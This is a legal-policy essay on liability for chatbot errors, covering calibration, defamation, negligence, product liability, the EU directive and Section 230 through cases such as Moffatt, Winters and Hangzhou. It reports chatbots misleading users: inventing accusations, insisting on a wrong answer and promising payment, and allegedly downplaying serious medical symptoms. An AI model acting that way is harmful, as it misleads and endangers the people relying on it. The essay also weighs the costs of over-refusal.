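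Features unrelated to accuracy can also make users more confident in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had people read models' explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and they trusted longer explanations more even though these were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence.

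Long answers are harder still, because one doubtful claim may appear among nineteen reliable ones. A single "I may be wrong" at the end would not have shown Reyes's patient which of the ten statements to check. *U-Lens* (2026) treats this as a separate design problem, in which users must first locate the uncertainty, then judge how serious it is and decide what to do about it.

### Whether a hedge changes the legal result

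A qualification in an advertisement changes what the company has to prove but does not remove the need for proof. "Right on 180 of 200 tax questions in our March test" is much easier to support than "90% accurate". Adding "may be" to an unsupported figure achieves little. The FTC's guidance on health advertising warns that vague qualifiers such as "may" and "helps" are unlikely to be adequate.

Companies can advertise calibration as a feature. If a company promises that its chatbot "knows when it doesn't know", it needs to test that ability. Checking a stated 90% confidence to within about 3 percentage points would take roughly 400 independent answers given at that confidence, and checking 50% confidence would take more than 1,000. A company whose model is right 83% of the time when it states 98% confidence should not make the promise.

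When a medical device reports a probability, regulators can test whether that probability is calibrated. If software gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, about 300 should turn out to have it. The stated uncertainty is then part of the device's performance, and a device could fail because that uncertainty was wrong. Expressing uncertainty does not take the product outside device law, since software that outputs "you may have diabetes" still offers help with a diagnosis.

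A device can also be calibrated for one group and badly wrong for another. If the diagnostic test in the earlier example displayed "79%" after every positive result, it would be calibrated at the specialist clinic but would overstate the risk almost tenfold in the general population, where only 8% of positive results were right. Doctors and patients have to act on the number, so the maker would still need to show how many ill people the device misses at the probability threshold it uses to recommend treatment.

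TransUnion's "potential match" alerts showed that a vague hedge in a background report achieves little. A precise figure, such as "a 2% chance that this is the same person", would mislead fewer lenders, but it would not excuse an agency that could have settled the question by comparing dates of birth.

Data protection law gives more weight to how an output is labelled. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, many outputs are statistically informed guesses, and organisations should record them as guesses, not facts. If a bank records "model estimates a 30% chance of missed payments", the record is accurate even if the customer never misses one. This reasoning would not apply if a chatbot wrote that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had "probably" murdered his sons, because no evidence supported such an estimate. The EU's ChatGPT taskforce has also already rejected warnings as a sufficient answer to inaccurate output.

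An accusation hedged with "probably" can still be defamatory. "Smith probably embezzled the charity's money" usually implies that the speaker knows something that points to Smith's guilt, just as "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can imply that the speaker knows of lies Jones has told. A percentage may make this worse, because "there is a 90% chance that Smith embezzled the money" sounds like the result of a calculation.

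US law does protect some hedged statements. In *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a speaker who is plainly offering a theory or conjecture, and not claiming to know verifiable facts, is not liable for it. A chatbot could accurately report that $40,000 is missing, that Smith and two others had access to the account, and that nobody has established who took it. Readers could then judge how weak the case against Smith is. If the chatbot invented the missing money, calling the rest conjecture would not protect the statement.

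English law separates degrees of accusation more formally. Since *Chase v News Group Newspapers* (2002), courts have distinguished between statements that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate them. A publisher relying on the defence of truth has to prove only the meaning it conveyed. Adding "probably" could therefore make a well-founded suspicion easier to defend. It would not help defend the fabricated claim that Mark Walters embezzled money, since there were no grounds even to investigate him.

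A calibrated system can still defame people, because courts assess defamation one person at a time. If a system accuses 1,000 people with a calibrated confidence of 90%, about 100 of the accusations will be false, and each person falsely accused can still complain. Recording the confidence could also increase the developer's liability. If engineers deliberately let their system publish accusations that it rates as only 30% likely to be true, a public figure could cite that choice as evidence of reckless disregard for the truth. A developer that never measured confidence would leave less evidence, and courts should be careful not to reward it for that.

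### Should the law require calibration?

A legal duty could require developers to test whether their systems' expressed confidence matches their accuracy, correct large gaps and publish the results. The executive order on federal AI purchases is already a limited precedent, because its truth-seeking principle includes a duty to acknowledge uncertainty.

One argument for a wider duty rests on the incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe. A developer that teaches its model to abstain may fall behind on accuracy rankings, even if its users would be better off. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove that disadvantage. Calibration is also a more realistic goal than perfect accuracy, because a developer can meet it on questions its model cannot answer. Finally, calibration would save users time. If the second chatbot in the earlier example marked 200 of its 1,000 answers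 as doubtful, someone who checked only those would find 160 of its 200 errors.

But a chatbot could satisfy a simple calibration rule without helping anyone, by attaching "80% confident" to every answer if 80% of its answers were right. Good average results can also hide dangerous errors. Suppose a system states 90% confidence on 500 film questions and 500 drug questions, and gets all the film questions and 80% of the drug questions right. It is perfectly calibrated overall, yet its drug answers are wrong twice as often as its stated confidence implies. A useful rule would have to require separate results for different subjects and a measure of how well the system distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

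Those separate tests would be expensive because calibration does not transfer reliably. Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions, then used the adjusted confidence to decide which questions from another set the models should answer. At a threshold of 0.75, this worked worse than telling the models they could abstain. A developer that calibrated its chatbot on history questions could not assume that the chatbot's confidence about tenancy law was also well calibrated.

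If a system hedges every sentence, users cannot tell the serious doubts from the routine ones and will probably ignore them all. A developer worried about penalties might have its system add "I could be mistaken" when it states the boiling point of water, which would make the system less calibrated and more annoying. Exact probabilities can also be absurd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

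Refusing to answer can do more harm than giving a hedged answer. In Moon's tests, the small models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer. A model that would be right on 35% of questions but answers only 9% withholds correct answers to at least 26%. In a film quiz, that loss outweighs the benefit of fewer wrong answers. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may also be better off with an answer that is 70% likely to be right, and clearly marked as such, than with no answer. The balance was much better for GPT-5-mini, which gave 4.6 percentage points fewer correct answers than o4-mini but 56 points fewer wrong ones.

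A law that set one threshold for a general chatbot would be too strict for some errors or too lax for others. The 2026 journal paper contrasts a made-up acronym, which does little damage, with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. In the United States, a requirement to express doubt about particular answers would also raise the First Amendment problem of compelled speech, especially on disputed subjects. A requirement to publish test results would be easier to defend because the results are factual.

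The case for a duty is strongest for products with a stated use. If a company sells software that displays a probability of stroke or a confidence score for a criminal record match, the law should require it to test those numbers on the kinds of people and records the product will handle. For general chatbots, a reporting duty makes more sense. Developers could publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at several stated penalties for wrong answers, separately for subjects such as medicine and law. They could still choose how cautious to make their systems, but a cautious system would no longer look worse just because it guessed less.

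Regulators should also require evidence that users respond to the warnings. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) offers a suitable design. It recorded whether participants accepted the model's answer, whether their own final answer was correct, and whether they opened the links or searched for themselves. A company could run the same experiment with and without its proposed warning. If the warning did not make people check doubtful answers more often, the company would have to change the warning.

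## Developers' duties and liability for wrong answers that people rely on

Some users will act on a chatbot's wrong answer despite warnings, and might take too much of a drug, eat a poisonous mushroom or miss a court deadline. Defamation and data protection law offer these users little, since the answer was not about them. They would usually have to sue for negligence, negligent misrepresentation or a defective product. Courts developed these claims in cases against drivers, accountants and manufacturers, and have only begun to apply them to chatbots.

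### Carelessness, false information and defective products

To win a negligence claim, a user has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their harm. Causation can be difficult to prove. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a mole is harmless, but that person would never have gone to a doctor, the answer did not cause their harm.

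Negligent misrepresentation is a form of negligence that covers false information. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which US courts often follow, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical injuries to people who reasonably act on it. For financial losses, the *Restatement* generally restricts liability to a limited group of people whom the supplier of the information meant to guide. An accountant who audits a company for a particular bank may have to compensate that bank, but a financial newspaper does not have to compensate every reader who bought shares because of a false report.

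Product liability is stricter than negligence, because a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation for injuries even if it took all possible care. The defect may be a manufacturing fault, a flawed design or a missing warning. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of California's highest court, if a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would greatly help a chatbot user, because the developer holds most of the test results.

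### A mushroom guide, a flight chart and a horseradish poultice

In 1988, two mushroom hunters in California relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher. The judges reasoned that a book's paper and print can be a product, but its ideas and expression cannot. They feared that liability without fault would deter people from writing on any subject where a mistake could hurt someone.

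The negligence claim failed too, because the court held that publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of their books. Putnam also didn't have to print a warning, because it could not have known what to warn about without checking the text, which it had no duty to do.

The hunters' best argument was a comparison with aeronautical charts. Jeppesen, which publishes charts for pilots, had lost several product liability cases after crashes. In one, its chart omitted the highest land near a landing site. In another, *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the mistake came from a landing procedure designed by the US government. Jeppesen was still liable, partly because it could have detected the mistake and asked the government to correct it.

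The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. This distinction is not very convincing, since the mushroom hunters also used the guide as a tool for one dangerous task. The court's better reason was that if the law covered instructions for picking mushrooms, judges would have to decide whether it also covered books on exercise, diet and how to live well.

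The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, reached a similar result in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object. She could still claim on other grounds, such as fault.

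### Which side a generated answer falls on

A chatbot's answer consists of words and can be about anything, so it resembles the mushroom guide more than the chart. But the reasons for protecting Putnam apply less well to a developer. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, and bought finished copies from a British publisher. A developer trains the model that composes the answer, so its role is closer to an author's. It can also use software to check answers at a scale that no publisher could manage. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, citing a case against *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had put its seal of approval on a product. A developer that advertises doctors' tests of its health answers comes closer to taking on that duty.

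Liability should depend on what the system does. An app that calculates an insulin dose from a doctor's plan is like a compass, and the judges in the mushroom case suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot that explains how insulin works is like a book, but one that tells a particular user how much to inject tonight is most like a professional adviser. The law usually requires advisers to take reasonable care, not to be right every time, so negligence seems the best fit for most harmful answers from general chatbots.

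Some claimants sue over an app's design instead of its words. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of his mother's claims. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

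Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between design and content illusory, because discussing an app's defects requires discussing what the app does. His objection is strong for wrong answers, since "this model invents drug doses" is a complaint about both. Other complaints are easier to separate. For example, a court can ask whether an app should have had a working way to report dangerous answers without judging whether any answer was true.

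According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, reportedly settled with five families in January 2026. No appeals court will therefore decide the point in this case.

### An airline's refund rule and a chatbot's promise to pay

The best-known ruling in favour of a misled user is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay. The tribunal called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026).

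The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually good for Moffatt. Air Canada was describing its own policy to its own customer, there was one correct answer, and his loss was the difference between two fares. If he had asked a general-purpose chatbot, its developer could have argued that it did not control the airline's rules and never meant to guide Air Canada's customers in particular. In the United States, the narrow rule on financial losses would make that a strong defence.

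China's Hangzhou Internet Court decided a case about a general chatbot in a ruling that became public in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It conceded the error after he showed it the university's official information. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

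The court rejected Liang's claim. It treated the chatbot as a service, so he had to prove fault, and it worried that strict liability would burden developers too heavily. It required the developer to take reasonable steps toward accuracy but not to guarantee it, in line with China's final rules on generative AI. The developer had used retrieval and displayed warnings, and Liang had not shown that the false answer caused him any loss. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final.

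The Hangzhou judges also held that the chatbot's promise of money did not bind the developer, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a contract on its own. The case differs from *Moffatt*, in which Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to explain its fares. Liang's developer had never offered to settle disputes through its chatbot, and few users would have believed that it had. Neither ruling lets a company avoid responsibility by blaming the software. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further, barring companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

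### The pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began by asking ChatGPT's GPT-4o model about geography, politics and the Bible. In October 2024 he asked about numbness in his thigh, and it recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Winters alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and that by early 2025 the chatbot was offering him a personal treatment plan.

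He later described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and not to consider the problem serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, and his doctors thought immobility was a likely cause. Hours earlier, he had asked about tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot replied that it was very likely minor.

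OpenAI has not admitted any of this. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) reports. ArentFox Schiff lists eight claims in the suit, including defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without a licence. The court has joined the suit to a group of similar cases against OpenAI, which already numbered twelve in February, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). It appears not to have ruled yet on the merits of Winters's claims.

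Other families have sued over health advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers an earlier suit by the mother of a student who died of an overdose. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

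Winters should have little trouble showing that OpenAI could foresee medical questions, because it had published HealthBench, its test of health conversations, two months before his embolism. His claim about fading warnings is more specific than Mark Walters's claim that OpenAI had released a model it knew would make mistakes. An expert could test Winters's claim by describing the same symptoms in the first message of a conversation and again after 300 messages.

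Causation will be harder to prove because Winters had become frustrated with doctors before he used ChatGPT, so OpenAI could argue that he might have stayed at home anyway. The company could also blame him for relying on a chatbot for so long. In California, a finding that he was partly at fault would normally reduce his compensation, not defeat the claim. If a jury set his losses at $1 million and found him 30% responsible, he would receive $700,000.

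Winters's lawyers want the law to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. That standard fits badly because a chatbot cannot examine a patient. A fairer test is whether the developer took reasonable care to make the system recognise signs of danger and send people to someone who could examine them. Taking such care can still be demanding. ArentFox Schiff cite a Mount Sinai evaluation in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, though that is a later product than the one Winters used.

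OpenAI's later improvements could also become evidence. In May 2026, it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%. California generally does not let a claimant use later safety measures to prove negligence, but its highest court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. But a better model in 2026 does not prove that OpenAI could have built it in 2024. A simple safeguard, such as repeating the advice to see a doctor whenever a user reports new symptoms, would be stronger evidence because it was already available in 2024.

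### What changes in the EU on December 9, 2026

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 law that the court interpreted in the horseradish case. A major software update can count as a new product, so a chatbot could come under the new rules when its developer replaces the model.

The directive expressly defines software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from that definition. The directive does not explain how to classify a chatbot, which is software whose main output is information.

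One reading follows the horseradish case, so a false answer is only information and cannot make the software defective. On the other reading, the answer shows how well the software works. The second reading is more persuasive because a chatbot's software composes the false sentence itself, whereas an e-book reader only displays what an author wrote. The argument is strongest for a product with a stated use, such as an app that recommends doses. The EU's highest court will probably have to decide how far it extends to general chatbots.

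The directive also covers only some kinds of loss:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss, such as Moffatt's fare |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Damage to reputation |
| Damage to property, unless people use it only for work | Damage to the defective product itself |
| Loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work | Losses suffered by companies |

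Someone injured like Winters could therefore use the directive, but someone who missed a tax deadline could not.

The new rules on evidence may matter most for language models. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents and, if the developer refuses, presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Developers cannot exclude this liability in their terms of service. They can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. It will rarely help with hallucinations, since developers have known about them for years.

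### The dispute over Section 230

In the United States, a developer may argue that Section 230 makes it immune. Under that law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a restaurant usually cannot sue a review site over a customer's false review. The protection does not cover information that the service was even partly responsible for creating or developing.

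The argument for immunity is that a model learned from other people's text and responds to a user's prompt, and the counterargument is that the model wrote a new sentence. If a chatbot quoted the Austrian newspaper's advice exactly, including the mistaken "two to five hours", its developer could plausibly claim that the newspaper provided the information. But if the newspaper had correctly printed "minutes" and the chatbot changed it to "hours", the mistake would come from the chatbot.

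Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, conclude that immunity from liability depends on a system's technical design. They compare systems that only quote sources, systems that use retrieval, models that write freely, and models that developers have trained further on human feedback. They urge courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage. If only exact quotations received immunity, developers would have a reason to quote more and invent less, but also to repeat false sources without checking them.

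OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences in a case over the death of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. Claimants reply that they are suing over design, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes their argument that Section 230 does not cover features such as persistent memory and a humanlike manner. The same approach has had some success against social media companies. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge again refused in November 2025 to let Section 230 end such a case before trial.

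*Garcia* is weaker precedent on Section 230 than some lawyers suggest. ArentFox Schiff describes the ruling as rejecting a Section 230 defence, but Goldman's detailed account includes no such holding. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a model's own answers. The developer's case looks weak for invented facts, because nobody else provided them.

### When a precaution is worth its price

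Without immunity, a negligence case turns on what the developer should have done. The formula from the discussion of false accusations compares a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents. For wrong answers that users rely on, a check is worth adding if

*c* < *e* × *a* × *f* × *H*,

where *c* is the cost of the check per answer, *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong answers that users act on, *f* is the share of errors that the check catches, and *H* is the average loss when someone acts on an error.

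Suppose an automatic check costs one cent per answer and catches half of the errors. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Question | Error rate | Share of wrong answers users act on | Average loss | Loss prevented per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film trivia | 5% | 10% | $1 | 0.25 cents |
| Court deadline | 2% | 20% | $500 | $1 |
| Drug dose | 0.1% | 20% | $50,000 | $5 |

The check is worth 500 times its price for answers about drug doses, but it costs more than it is worth for film trivia, even though the trivia answers are wrong 50 times as often.

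A more expensive precaution can give a different result. If a pharmacist could review each dose for $10 and catch 90% of the errors, the review would prevent only $9 of harm per answer, so the developer would not have to pay for it. If the error rate were 0.2%, the review would prevent $18 of harm, and skipping it would look negligent. But if the developer already ran the automatic check, the pharmacist would have only half as many errors to find at that rate, and the review would again cost more than it saved.

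Blocking correct answers also has a cost. Suppose the one-cent check blocks 3% of correct answers about doses, and each blocked answer costs the user $20 in time and delay. This raises the cost of the check from one cent to about 61 cents per answer. The check is still worthwhile at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but not below about 1 in 8,200. If it never blocked a correct answer, it would be worthwhile until the error rate fell below 1 in 500,000. A check that blocks some correct answers can therefore be reasonable for an old model but do more harm than good on a more accurate one.

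Real cases will be harder to estimate. A few deaths may account for most of the average loss, and developers often do not know how many users act on an answer. Juries also see the badly injured person but not the people who would have been hurt if the developer had blocked the answer. Still, estimates let a developer explain its choice, and a developer that never tried to make them will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

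### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

Existing law already supports five duties, although no single statute lists them. Negligence law supports testing, warnings and monitoring. Advertising law requires evidence for product claims, and both data protection and defamation law give companies reasons to deal with complaints. The developer and the deployer can each do a different part of the work:

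| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Test for foreseeable uses | Test common high-risk subjects, reworded questions and long conversations | Test the finished product on its own customers' questions |
| Keep the evidence | Record results and known weaknesses for each model version | Record the version, instructions and documents the product used |
| Warn specifically | Tell deployers and users which tasks the model does badly | Put the warning next to the risky answer |
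| Act on complaints | Investigate faults in the model and retest after a fix | Correct its own documents and report model faults to the developer |
| Monitor after release | Look for patterns across many deployers | Check samples of real answers and suspend a failing function |

The developer should be responsible for faults that only it can see or repair, and the deployer for faults that depend on what it uses the model for and the data it supplies. If a bank gives its chatbot last year's interest rates, the bank is at fault. If the bank supplies the right rates but the model often misreads tables, the developer should have tested for that and warned its customers. The bank shares the blame if a few trial questions would have exposed the problem.

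Product liability has a similar rule for parts. A component supplier is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier substantially helped to build it into a product and this made the product defective. Judge Conway let Garcia pursue Google on this basis because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and helped to integrate it. Goldman fears that anyone who supplies a language model could become liable for whatever other companies build with it. The rule is narrower than that if courts apply it carefully, since a deployer's bad instructions do not make a sound model defective.

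A contract between two companies can determine which one ultimately pays, but it does not stop an injured customer from suing either. ArentFox Schiff advises healthcare organisations to negotiate compensation from their AI suppliers for hallucinations and missed emergencies. It also recommends comparing a tool's performance with that of clinicians before using it, and deciding in advance when to withdraw it.

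Some of their advice to developers is riskier. They suggest that a system should end high-risk health conversations automatically, and Winters is asking the court to order this for emergencies. A person having a heart attack might then lose the only source of help they had thought to use. The system should at least tell them to call an ambulance before it ends the conversation, and keep that message on the screen.

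Developers will also find it increasingly hard to call health advice an unexpected use. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets users bring connected medical records and Apple Health data into a conversation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that hundreds of physicians helped write the tests for the feature, and that OpenAI still warned that ChatGPT can get medical questions wrong. The tests are good evidence of care, but the warning would be more useful if it identified the kinds of question the model got wrong in those tests.

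### The case against wider liability

Wider liability could make useful services disappear. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine helped drive several American manufacturers out of the market, although the vaccine saved far more people than it harmed. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A chatbot that answers health questions for free could be just as vulnerable, because its developer earns almost nothing from a good answer but could owe millions for a bad one. The developer's safest business decision might be to refuse all medical questions.

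Winters's lawsuit shows how this could happen. He wants the court to order that the chatbot always refuse to diagnose or recommend treatment. Such a rule might have protected him, but it would also stop the chatbot from telling another user that sudden weakness on one side of the body may mean a stroke.

Negligence law can take these benefits into account, because liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable precautions, not just on whether someone got hurt. This is a good reason to prefer it to strict liability for general chatbots. But a cautious company may still fear that a jury will overlook the people its product has helped. A statute could reduce that fear by protecting developers that meet published testing and reporting standards, as long as they do not ignore known dangers. A fund like the one for vaccines would be harder to run for chatbots, because doctors can often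 list the injuries a vaccine may cause, while a chatbot's advice could contribute to almost any injury.

Liability may also favour large firms. If a testing programme costs $2 million, a company with 500 million users pays less than half a cent per user, while a start-up with 10,000 users pays $200. Goldman adds that developers might stop letting other companies build on their models, which would make the industry more concentrated. But a start-up that builds on another company's model can choose one with published test results and test only its own use of it. For a chatbot that answers questions about one airline's fares, that might take a few days.

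If developers were immune from liability for dangerous answers, the people who received those answers would bear the losses, and companies that spent money on safety would be at a disadvantage. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific technical improvements. Courts can do this by asking claimants to identify a safeguard that would have prevented the harm, and by requiring developers to disclose the tests that show whether it would have worked.
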